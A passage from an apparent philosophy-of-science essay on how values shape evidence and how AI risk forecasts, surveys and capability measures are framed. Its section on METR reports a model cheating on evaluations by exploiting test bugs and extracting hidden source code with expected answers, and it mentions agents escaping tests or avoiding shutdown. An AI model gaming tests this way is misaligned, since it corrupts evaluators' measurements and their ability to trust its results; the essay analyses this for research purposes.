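| **Outside the assessment of evidence** | Allowed: a researcher rejects a method because it would make primates suffer. | Allowed: a researcher thinks an animal experiment is probably justified, but drops it in case her moral reasoning is wrong. |
| **Inside the assessment of evidence** | Forbidden: a pathologist records a healthy liver because she wants the chemical to be safe. | Allowed: a pathologist asks for a second opinion before recording a healthy liver, because a missed cancer could cost lives. |

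The primate example comes from Douglas. The example of the researcher who drops her experiment comes from Lewens, who points out that people can be unsure of their moral conclusions as well as their factual ones, and can consider how bad it would be to be wrong about either.

In a 2016 handbook chapter, Douglas describes assessing evidence in two steps. The dam engineer would first work out how strongly her measurements support the claim that the dam will hold, using only epistemic values such as consistency. She would then ask whether the remaining doubt is small enough to write "The dam is sound", and at this step she should consider the families in the valley.

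Douglas's ban on a direct role for values in accepting theories applies to elegance as well as to moral and political values. She doesn't want physicists to accept a theory because it is elegant, since the world is only sometimes elegant. She makes an exception for simplicity in how a theory fits the data, as when one smooth curve runs close to many scattered points, because that indicates truth. She therefore thinks the value-free ideal is too lax about some values and too strict about others.

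The line between internal and external work is less clear than the table suggests. Lewens notes that before a scientist enters the laboratory, she has to judge which hypotheses are likely enough to be worth testing, and that in the middle of an experiment she may have to decide whether to kill an injured rat to end its pain. He proposes to drop the distinction and keep what he takes to be the core of Douglas's view, that values cannot serve as evidence for scientific hypotheses.

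The three permitted combinations also need a limit. Tobacco companies paid for research into other causes of the diseases that smoking causes, to confuse doctors and the public. A toxicologist who wants a hormone-like pollutant to look harmless can test it on a breed of animal that barely responds to hormones. In *The importance of values for science*, Douglas (2023) takes this example from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. The companies chose a topic and the toxicologist chooses a method, both choices where the table permits a direct role, and the toxicologist could still interpret her results honestly. Douglas therefore requires scientists to value inquiry itself, so that their other values may guide which question they ask but may not fix the answer in advance.

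This requirement shifts the question from the toxicologist's reasons to whether her study could have detected harm if there was any. An outsider can often answer that by looking up how the animals respond to hormones.

### The regulator who hates the industry

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, found that Douglas had explained her distinction in several ways that do not match. Sometimes the distinction is *logical*, between treating a value as a reason for a claim and using it to decide how much evidence is enough. At other times it is about *consequences*, and a value plays a direct role if the scientist accepts a claim to bring about some result, and an indirect role if she is worried about what would follow from a mistake.

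A value's role in research cannot count as direct simply because the consequence at stake follows directly from a scientist's claim. Elliott imagines scientists who wrongly declare a pesticide fairly safe, after which regulators allow wide use of it and more people get cancer. The cancers follow quite directly from the declaration, but a scientist who worried about them beforehand would be worrying about the consequences of error, which Douglas counts as an indirect role for values.

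The logical reading and the consequence reading can conflict, as they do for another of Elliott's characters, a regulator who hates the chemical industry and chooses a method that tends to overstate how harmful chemicals are. Suppose he faces a simpler decision, whether to call a pesticide dangerous when he thinks there is a 15% chance that it causes cancer. A false alarm would do 20 units of harm to farmers, and a miss would do 80 units of harm to the public. His threshold for calling the pesticide dangerous is therefore 20%, so he should not call it dangerous. But he would also enjoy seeing the manufacturer go bankrupt, which would happen after any warning, true or false, and he values that at 10 units. He now counts a false alarm as a loss of only 10 units and a miss as a loss of 90. His threshold drops to 10%, and he calls the pesticide dangerous.

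On the logical reading, his hatred played an indirect role, because it changed how much evidence he required but not his estimate that the chance of cancer is 15%. On the consequence reading, it played a direct role, because he issued the warning partly to get a result he wanted.

Douglas has since replied that the distinction is "first and foremost" logical. That makes her rule about roles clearer, but it also means the regulator doesn't break it. She can still criticise him for having bad values, but only on grounds other than that rule.

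Elliott raises a deeper problem for the consequence reading by asking why scientists should consider the harm that follows from mistakes but not the good that follows from being right. Douglas answers that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty not to be reckless or negligent, but no duty to produce the best results they can. Someone who thinks they do have that duty would want them to count both the harm and the good. In many cases, the two kinds of consequence are also inseparable. A patient's recovery is the benefit of correctly approving a drug and also what she loses if a regulator wrongly rejects it, so anyone who counts the harm of a wrong rejection has already counted that benefit.

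Elliott considers another interpretation, in which values may influence what scientists accept as a basis for action but not what they believe. He finds it promising but undeveloped, partly because some philosophers define a belief as something a person is prepared to act on, which would remove the distinction between acceptance and belief.

### How much of the old ideal is left

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have the opposite complaint, that Douglas's position is too close to the ideal she set out to replace, since both stop moral and political values from helping to determine what the evidence is. They also asked whether such values might be logically, epistemically, pragmatically or ethically necessary at the core of scientific reasoning, and found conceptual problems with each proposal. (*Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology*, a published comment on their article,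 disputes part of what they say about pragmatic necessity, using the Environmental Protection Agency's methods for testing chemicals rapidly.)

They are right about the ban itself. According to Elliott, Hempel already held that values are irrelevant to how well evidence confirms a hypothesis but relevant to the rules for accepting one. Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to leave acceptance to others, would have agreed that values are irrelevant to confirmation.

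Douglas departs from the value-free ideal at an earlier stage, when researchers record their data. A pathologist may consider the harm of missing a cancer when she classifies doubtful slides, and everyone else then uses her count as evidence. The harm has influenced the data, although nobody has treated it as evidence. A strict defender of the ideal could not accept this influence.

Douglas keeps the part of the value-free ideal that bans using values as evidence for a claim, and this ban is useful to people who disagree about policy. A factory owner and an environmental campaigner who both accept it can discuss how strongly a set of slides supports the claim that dioxin causes cancer, and neither may cite the factory's jobs or the river's fish as evidence for or against that claim. They will still need to know how the pathologist classified the doubtful slides.

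### Telling a high standard from a wish

Suppose a forecaster concludes that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century, but publishes 10% because she fears that a low figure would make politicians complacent. Her concern for human survival is then a reason for the number itself, which Douglas forbids. She is not guarding against error, because politicians might become complacent on hearing 3% even if it were correct. Her choice is therefore forbidden on both the logical reading and the consequence reading. If she instead feared that 3% was too low, she could spend another month looking for dangers she had missed, and her concern would play an indirect role. She could also publish 3% and add that she considers that risk intolerable.

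But a reader who sees "10%" can't tell her figure from that of a colleague who honestly arrived at 10%. Elliott thinks this problem makes Douglas's distinction less useful for policing science, and that scientists often could not apply it even to themselves. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Heil, in which a child learns to view evidence against his friends "in a special light". The child might be demanding more proof before he believes ill of them, or giving each piece of evidence less weight than it deserves, and he probably doesn't know which. Elliott adds that a research team may have mixed motives. If two members choose a cautious method because they fear missing a danger, and a third chooses it to hurt the industry, it is unclear whether their joint paper breaks the rule.

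Douglas answers that observers can look at how a scientist responds to new evidence over time. Two toxicologists might both say that nobody has shown a chemical to be harmful, when the evidence makes harm 70% likely. The first requires 95% before he will call it harmful, because a ban would ruin a town. The second just doesn't want the chemical to be harmful. New studies raise the probability to 90%, and neither changes his mind. When further studies raise it to 97%, the first says that the chemical is harmful and the second looks for faults in the studies.

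The test works in this case, but it takes several studies, and a regulator may have to decide after the first. Elliott also notes that the second toxicologist can defend himself by saying that a mistake would be so terrible that even 97% is not enough. Douglas replies that people deciding whether to rely on him don't need to find out whether this is his real reason. Either his values really are that lopsided or he is using them in place of evidence, and both are reasons to turn to someone else. This is sound advice for a mayor choosing an adviser, at least if the mayor doesn't share the lopsided values, but it is a poor basis for accusing the toxicologist of misconduct.

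Observers can detect the misuse of values more easily if scientists state their standards of evidence beforehand. Douglas counts demanding ever stronger evidence to avoid an unwelcome conclusion as an abuse of values in science. A toxicologist who wrote down a 95% threshold before the studies began can't quietly raise it to 99% when the results go against him. He could still bias his interpretation of each study so that the combined evidence never reaches 95%, and only people who go through the studies themselves would notice.

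The rule could still be correct despite these problems. Elliott compares it to a moral theory that correctly defines right actions but is hard to use when deciding what to do. He suggests supplementing it with advisory committees and working groups in which scientists, members of the public and interested organisations look for the values that have influenced a body of research.

### Ethical reasons as evidence

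Lewens challenges the ban rather than the possibility of enforcing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Careful ethical reasoning is not wishful thinking.
2. Some scientific hypotheses have evaluative content.
3. Ethical reasons can support the evaluative content of such a hypothesis.
4. So values can properly play a direct role inside the assessment of evidence.

Lewens draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for the first premise. Wanting scientists to use rats is a terrible reason to conclude that using them is right. Someone defending their use in a vaccine study would normally say that the vaccine could help many people and that the animals will suffer very little. Those considerations are relevant, unlike the cuteness of rats or the boredom of the researchers. Lewens compares the benefits of the vaccine to an X-ray image that partly supports a claim about the structure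 of DNA. In both cases, someone offers a reason that others can examine.

He adds that the slogan "values are not evidence" is appealing partly because the word "values" brings to mind single words like "solidarity". A single word can't support anything, but that is also true of scientific words like "distribution". A biologist has to make a statement about how similar species are distributed around the globe to support the theory of evolution, just as an ethicist has to make a statement to support the use of rats.

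The first premise does not refute Douglas by itself. Even careful reasoning about how bad a flood would be gives no evidence about whether the dam will fail. In recent work, Douglas has stated her view as the claim that normative claims cannot confirm *descriptive* ones. The ban therefore covers all of science only if scientific hypotheses are always descriptive, which is the question the second premise addresses. One of Alexandrova's mixed claims is that early learning difficulties have a disproportionate impact on life well-being. The terms "difficulties", "disproportionate" and "well-being" all seem to involve a standard of how things should go. To establish the claim, a researcher seems to need an ethical argument about what well-being is, as well as measurements.

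Lewens then offers the best reply he can find on Douglas's behalf, which is that values only guide the choice of *definitions* in a mixed claim, and the claim itself can be purely descriptive, like a count of COVID-19 deaths under the 28-day rule. That choice comes before anyone tests the hypothesis, at a stage where values can legitimately play a direct role.

His answer is that choosing a definition is sometimes the very thing that scientists are researching. His example is a 2012 article by the conservation geneticist Richard Frankham and nine co-authors, who asked which definition of "species" conservation biologists should use. The choice can affect which animals get help. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began to assess African elephants as two species rather than one. It had listed the single species as vulnerable, but it listed the savanna elephant as endangered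 and the forest elephant as critically endangered. (Lewens doesn't claim that the hope of protecting elephants influenced that decision.)

Frankham and his co-authors compared several definitions. Under the *biological* species concept, two animals belong to the same species if they could breed with each other. Under the *diagnostic phylogenetic* concept, a species is the smallest group with a shared line of descent that biologists can tell apart from other groups. The authors said openly that definitions used in conservation should do as much as possible for conservation, and they argued against the diagnostic concept on that basis:

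1. As people take over land, they break up habitats and leave small, isolated populations of animals.
2. Chance genetic changes build up quickly in small populations, so biologists can soon tell one population from another.
3. Under the diagnostic concept, each population may then count as a separate species.
4. Conservationists are reluctant to bring in mates from what they regard as another species.
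5. So close relatives breed with each other, and their offspring are less healthy.

A definition that lumps too many animals together causes the opposite problem, because conservationists may cross animals that have adapted to different surroundings. Lewens imagines crossing an animal suited to hunting deer with one suited to hunting mice. Their offspring starve because they are suited to prey of a size that doesn't exist. Frankham and his co-authors concluded that the biological concept strikes a reasonable balance between the two dangers.

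Here the benefit to conservation is part of the case for the scientific conclusion that the diagnostic concept is the wrong one for conservation biology. This is not wishful thinking, since a critic could show that crossing distant populations does more harm than expected. Lewens answers the objection that such work isn't really science by pointing out that professional scientists wrote the article and a scientific journal published it. He adds that defining science as purely empirical makes Douglas's ban true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

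Lewens has found a legitimate direct role for values, and Douglas's original slogan was too broad. But his example is a claim about which definition biologists *should* use, and nobody in this debate doubts that a "should" needs a value premise. A strict defender of the division could separate the article's argument into an empirical claim, that the diagnostic concept will lead to more inbreeding, and a value judgment, that conservationists ought to avoid this outcome. The importance of saving species doesn't make the empirical claim more likely to be true. Lewens leaves open whether values could ever support a purely descriptive claim, but he offers no example. Douglas's narrower ban therefore still applies to claims like "The dam will fail" and "AI will cause human extinction".

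### The new demarcation problem

Philosophers of science used to argue about how to tell science from pseudoscience, which they called the demarcation problem. In *The New Demarcation Problem*, Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022) gave that name to the task of telling legitimate influences of values on science from illegitimate ones. They think philosophers should turn to this task because specialists now generally agree that values have to play some part in the core of science. Betz is among the specialists who do not agree. In a talk abstract, Holman draws the line between managing the risk of error, which scientists cannot avoid, and distorting research.

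Douglas's rule about roles is one candidate for the line, and its rivals can usefully be tried on a single case. Suppose an agency has 1,000 untested chemicals and enough money either to test ten thoroughly or to run a quick test on all of them that will wrongly flag some harmless ones. It picks the quick test because it wants to protect the public soon.

Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte propose that moral and social values must not conflict with values that promote the discovery of truth. Suppose an agency can run a quick test on 1,000 chemicals or a slower, more reliable test on only some of them. The quick test is less reliable for each chemical, but the agency learns something about all 1,000. Douglas objects that people may not be able to tell which choice served the truth until long afterwards.

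*Douglas on Values* (Elliott 2013) focuses instead on the goals of the research and on how openly scientists communicate about their values. If the agency prefers speed to accuracy and says so, it may use the quick test, and a manufacturer whose product is flagged will know how far to trust the result. But goals can be bad. The tobacco companies' research served their goal of confusing people very well, although they could hardly have been open about that goal.

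Janet Kourany would therefore require sound social values as well as sound evidence, which rules out the tobacco companies. Hicks (2014) thinks Douglas's distinction doesn't adequately analyze two cases, and also draws on ethics. He argues that a drug company that distorts its research for profit has its priorities backwards, because the industry's proper aim is health. But people disagree about which values are sound, and Douglas asks what Kourany would have scientists do when strong evidence supports a theory that conflicts with good values. If they may reject the theory for that reason, wishful thinking is allowed again.

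For Helen Longino, the safeguard is the scientific community rather than the individual scientist. She wants public forums for criticism, scientists who respond to it, shared standards and a presumption that everyone has equal intellectual authority. Critics with different values might notice, for instance, that the quick test misses chemicals that mainly affect pregnant women. Such criticism is the best remedy for influences that scientists can't see in themselves, but a pathologist judging a doubtful slide alone still needs to know which reasons she may use. Douglas makes roughly this objection.

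The line may also depend on politics. *Demarcation Problems Old and New* treats creation science as an example of wishful thinking, but argues that some conservatives who reject environmental research are responding rationally to science that contains values they don't share. On this account, philosophers can't solve the new demarcation problem without deciding what science is for in a liberal democracy. If the agency's test reflects a preference for caution that half the country rejects, that half has grounds to object even if every scientist followed Douglas's rule.

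*No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem?"* (2022) surveys fifty years of environmental and health policy and suggests that no single strategy may suit all the settings in which scientists give advice. That seems likely, since the strategies address different complaints. A manufacturer who says that an agency's quick test is too crude is disputing the agency's goals, and the agency can reply that it openly chose speed. That reply would not help if a technician had flagged his product because she dislikes the company.

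## Choosing what to measure and how to state it

An engineer can keep every wish out of her estimate and still push the authorities towards the decision she prefers. Suppose she has found a 5% chance that the dam will fail within ten years, with the same risk every year, and a 1% chance that a newer dam upstream will. All of these sentences are then true:

- The dam has about a 0.5% chance of failing next year.
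- It has about a 40% chance of failing within a century.
- It has a 95% chance of standing for the next ten years.
- It is five times as likely to fail in ten years as the newer dam.

A resident who hears "0.5%" may ignore it, while one who hears "40%" may put his house up for sale. The engineer had to pick a time span and a wording because she can't state a probability without them. She also picked an *endpoint*, the outcome that a study or forecast measures. She estimated how likely the dam was to fail, but could have estimated how many people would drown or whether the town would lose its water. Douglas's ban on using values as evidence doesn't cover any of these choices.

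### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how much wording alone can affect people's choices. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read descriptions of the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another read them in terms of deaths.

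| Wording | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: **72%** chose this | A one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will: **28%** |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: **22%** chose this | A one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will: **78%** |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same options. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by what people compare an outcome with. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, and they tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. Those who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses, which they will often gamble to avoid.

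Expertise does little to protect people from being swayed by how figures are stated. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil, Tversky and other colleagues, 84% of doctors chose surgery over radiation for lung cancer when the outcomes were stated as chances of survival, but only 50% did when the same outcomes were stated as chances of death.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers of the disease problem may not be making a mistake. They could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the certain programme could save more people than the stated number. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the framing effect disappeared when he changed the wording to "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". If he is right, more precise wording would help, but few public reports are written that way.

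The engineer can avoid much of the problem by giving both versions, "a 5% chance of failing and a 95% chance of standing", but journalists often give only one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half the researchers in a survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. It was equally true that half had put it at 5% or less. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans said there was a real risk of AI destroying humanity, and Kommersant put that total in its headline, *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*. The total combined 17% who thought this outcome almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. An editor could have written "Fewer than one in five Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity" from the same data.

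### Eleven hours or 270

Wording changes how people react to a result, but the choice of what to measure can change the result itself. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

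METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

An estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the estimate is instead 270 hours, the model can do almost seven weeks of full-time work. Two people who agree on everything the model did could therefore disagree about whether it is behind its rivals or far ahead of them.

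The best figure depends on what someone wants to know. A manager deciding how much work she can safely delegate should count cheating as failure. A security officer has more reason to study the cheating, since a model that finds flaws in a test may also find them in a bank's security. But 270 hours is a poor measure of that skill too, because a model that copies the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work. Another option is to discard the attempts, but this left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

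METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which works only if the testers catch the cheating. Having a standard makes it harder to pick whichever rule gives a welcome answer. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Quoting "270 hours" alone repeats a correct calculation but omits METR's warning against relying on it.

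### What an extinction forecast asserts

Estimating the probability of extinction from AI involves similar choices, but people often leave them unstated. Hubinger wrote that AI could "kill all humans", while his colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what would be similarly bad to human extinction.

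People who expect the same events can give different probabilities depending on which of the two phrases a question uses. Suppose two forecasters both see a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 6% chance that it takes permanent control of the world but keeps people comfortable. Both will say 4% if asked about AI killing all humans. If the question is about "extinction or similarly bad outcomes", a forecaster who thinks permanent loss of control is about as bad as extinction, even if people are comfortable, will say 10%, while one who finds that life acceptable will still say 4%. An answer to the broader question is a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense, because it depends on a judgment about which lives are worth living.

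Benthall noticed the same shift in Hinton's remark to the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. People keep billions of chickens, so chickens are in no danger of extinction. The comparison is a warning about domination, which a forecast of extinction does not cover.

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. Benthall considers a person who uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. He regards the virus as the direct hazard and the AI as something that made it cheaper, and he suspects somebody might have invented the virus a little later anyway. An AI regulator may attribute the deaths to AI because better safeguards could have prevented them, while a health official may blame weak defences against epidemics. Both can be right, since most disasters have several causes and people tend to name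 the one they could have changed. A forecaster who counts every disaster in which AI plays some part will give a higher probability than one who counts only those caused by machines acting against everyone's wishes.

Reports of a risk estimate can drop its time span or change it. The Czech site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, but it didn't say by when. Hubinger gave his figure for "the next decade", which runs to 2036, and the Los Angeles Times quoted him accurately in the body of its article. But the summary above the article said that Anthropic researchers estimated a more than 10% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity this decade", which leaves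 about four years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over four. Hubinger's four-year figure should be even lower, because he expects the danger to come from later models.

The summary also combined a probability with "could". "AI could kill everyone" means only that this is possible, so it is true whether the chance is 50% or one in a million. "There is a 10% chance that AI *will* kill everyone" is a much stronger claim. "There is a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone" might mean the same thing, or it might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to. Being able to do something is very different from doing it. Nuclear powers, for example, have been able to destroy cities for decades but have rarely done so. Coxon used "could" when he described what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger used it before giving his number. Critics who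 reject a "could" claim have to say that the event is impossible, which is difficult to defend, so the claim is hard to refute but conveys little.

### Lost potential

Philosophers who study the worst possible outcomes often use a broader endpoint than extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Ord takes to include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

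These definitions are broad for a good reason. Most people would consider a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow a disaster of the same general kind as extinction, and a definition that counted only deaths would exclude it. But the definitions also cover futures that many people would not mind. Suppose humanity lives on in peace for a million years, about as rich as Switzerland is today, and never settles another planet or develops much new technology. Bostrom calls this permanent stagnation and classifies it as an existential catastrophe. The farmer, who wants his descendants to work the same valley he does, might call it a success.

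Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe. If AI systems killed every human and went on to lead rich and happy lives, Earth-originating intelligent life would not be extinct, and whether its potential had been destroyed would depend on what the lives of those systems were worth. "AI will kill all humans" and "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" are therefore different forecasts, and either could come true without the other.

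Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to definitions of this kind in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the most influential approach to the subject, which they call techno-utopian, combines the study of how humanity might die out with an ethical view of the long-term future, one that few people share. Someone who measures a catastrophe by lost potential will rank dangers by how much of a vast technological future they threaten. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

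Bostrom and Ord could reply from their own texts that "potential" does not commit anyone to colonising space, because neither claims to know which future would be best. Bostrom wrote that people may be confused about what is valuable and should keep their options open until they understand it better. Ord deliberately left open exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. On this reading, a monk and an engineer can both accept the definition and supply their own views of what is worth achieving, much as an egalitarian and her opponent can share the concept of justice.

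The reply answers the charge that the definition dictates one view of the good future, but it doesn't help with forecasting. A forecaster who writes "a 10% chance of existential catastrophe" has to decide which futures to count, and a more open definition leaves more of that decision to her. The advice to keep options open is also a value judgment, and a community that wants to close some options permanently, such as human cloning, may disagree with it. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right about how to report probabilities. A forecaster who gives separate figures for extinction, lasting collapse and permanent tyranny tells readers more than one who gives only the total, and readers can leave out any outcome they don't consider catastrophic.

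### One survey, several questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has measured how wording affects survey answers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and asked different groups differently worded questions about the worst outcomes of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the method.

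| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they do so within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI systems cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 9% |

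Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The two medians are inconsistent, but individual respondents may not have been, because different people answered each question.

Tversky and Derek Koehler had reported a similar effect in *Support Theory* (1994). People estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Naming a specific cause seems to bring to mind cases that a general description doesn't. Mentioning "human inability to control" AI may likewise remind researchers of a story they already know.

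Adding a limit of 100 years hardly changed the answers. This makes sense if researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, and a commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies later. The commenter also suggested that some people may think severe disempowerment would be good. Those people could expect disempowerment without expecting an "extremely bad" outcome, which might help explain why 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes while between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment.

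The choice between mean and median mattered more than any of the wordings. A minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to three times the median. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* then reported the 5% median as the mean. Researchers who reuse the question can also get very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience's average answer beforehand was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different, but the question was also asked two years later, to people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed. AI Impacts' comparison is better evidence of the effect of wording because its groups came from the same survey.

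AI Impacts collected its next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, the Hungarian site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This rise in the median, over a little more than a year, was as large as the one produced in 2023 by mentioning lost control in the question. Both increases may look bigger than they are, because people like round numbers and a small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The means moved by only two or three percentage points.

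Half the researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%, according to quartiles that the writer Richard Hanania reported. Only about 10% of those invited responded. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

Questions about dates showed a larger effect. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and the survey team could not fully explain it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

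How worried researchers seem also depends on whether the question mentions the risk. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or comparable disempowerment. But when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. These results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still worry mostly about faked videos. A campaigner could accurately quote the 51% and a lobbyist the 3%.

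Sometimes the error comes after the survey, when someone describes the result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. A report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the Institute corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can be very different. An expert who is sure that 23% of her colleagues will vote for "rapid" and the rest for something slower may think there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid".

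### The concerned and the sceptical

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute described an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all specialists in the field, and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

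The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a fall in population or economic output to a tiny fraction of today's level that lasts a million years. This definition doesn't depend on any view of humanity's potential. The median estimate was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, a ratio of more than 160 to 1.

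Weeks of discussion did not bring the groups much closer. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The groups were much closer when asked instead whether AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. A reader who had seen only the 0.12% figure would have concluded that the sceptics saw almost nothing to fear.

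But neither group had persuaded the other. The researchers had widened the outcome and extended the deadline by more than nine centuries at the same time, so we can't tell from the two medians which change mattered more. People who gave the same answer may also have expected different things. One person who answers 35% may foresee machines seizing power in the 2050s, and another a slow decline in happiness around the year 2700. They would probably want different policies now, since the slow decline would leave centuries to see whether it begins. The result does show that the sceptics were not simply confident that AI would turn out well.

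### Losses small enough to count

Nobody can earn a track record by forecasting extinction, but people can check forecasts of smaller losses. In a September 2026 column, the economist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters ranging from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. For roughly a billion deaths, they put the chance below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. (They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.)

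If forecasters give a billion-pound loss a 20% chance each year and one happens every year for five years, people will have good reason to distrust their other figures. Smaller events may also help predict larger ones. Leaks at a chemical plant are evidence about the chance of an explosion because the same worn valves can cause both. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and damages a company's servers may be a similar warning. Losses from AI-written scam emails are not, because even a large number of scams isn't evidence that a machine would resist being turned off.

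A record of few small losses can also give false comfort. Hubinger's fear concerns systems far more capable than today's, and if those behave differently, ten years with few losses from weaker systems will be poor evidence about them. Small losses are therefore a useful addition to forecasts of extinction but a weak substitute for them.

Thresholds also involve value judgments, even when they look neutral. Choosing to measure fraud in pounds, with a threshold of a billion, means counting a fraud that takes £100,000 from each of 10,000 investors and leaving out one that takes £500 from each of a million poor families.

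Some outcomes can't be measured in money or deaths. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies, besides China and Russia, would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. When the forecast didn't assume rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in that group to stay about the same. The question used the Economist Intelligence Unit's published democracy index, so even someone who favors authoritarian rule could look up the answer.

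### Once the question is fixed

A defender of the strict division can accept nearly all of this and reply, as with the count of COVID-19 deaths, that values may decide which question people ask but not the answer. Someone who loves humanity and someone who despises it should, if they have the same evidence, give the same probability that AI will have killed every human by the end of 2036. Likewise, the three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol produced different figures, but anyone who applies one of them to METR's data should get METR's figure for that rule.

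This is correct, and it answers critics who call a number subjective merely because somebody chose what to measure.

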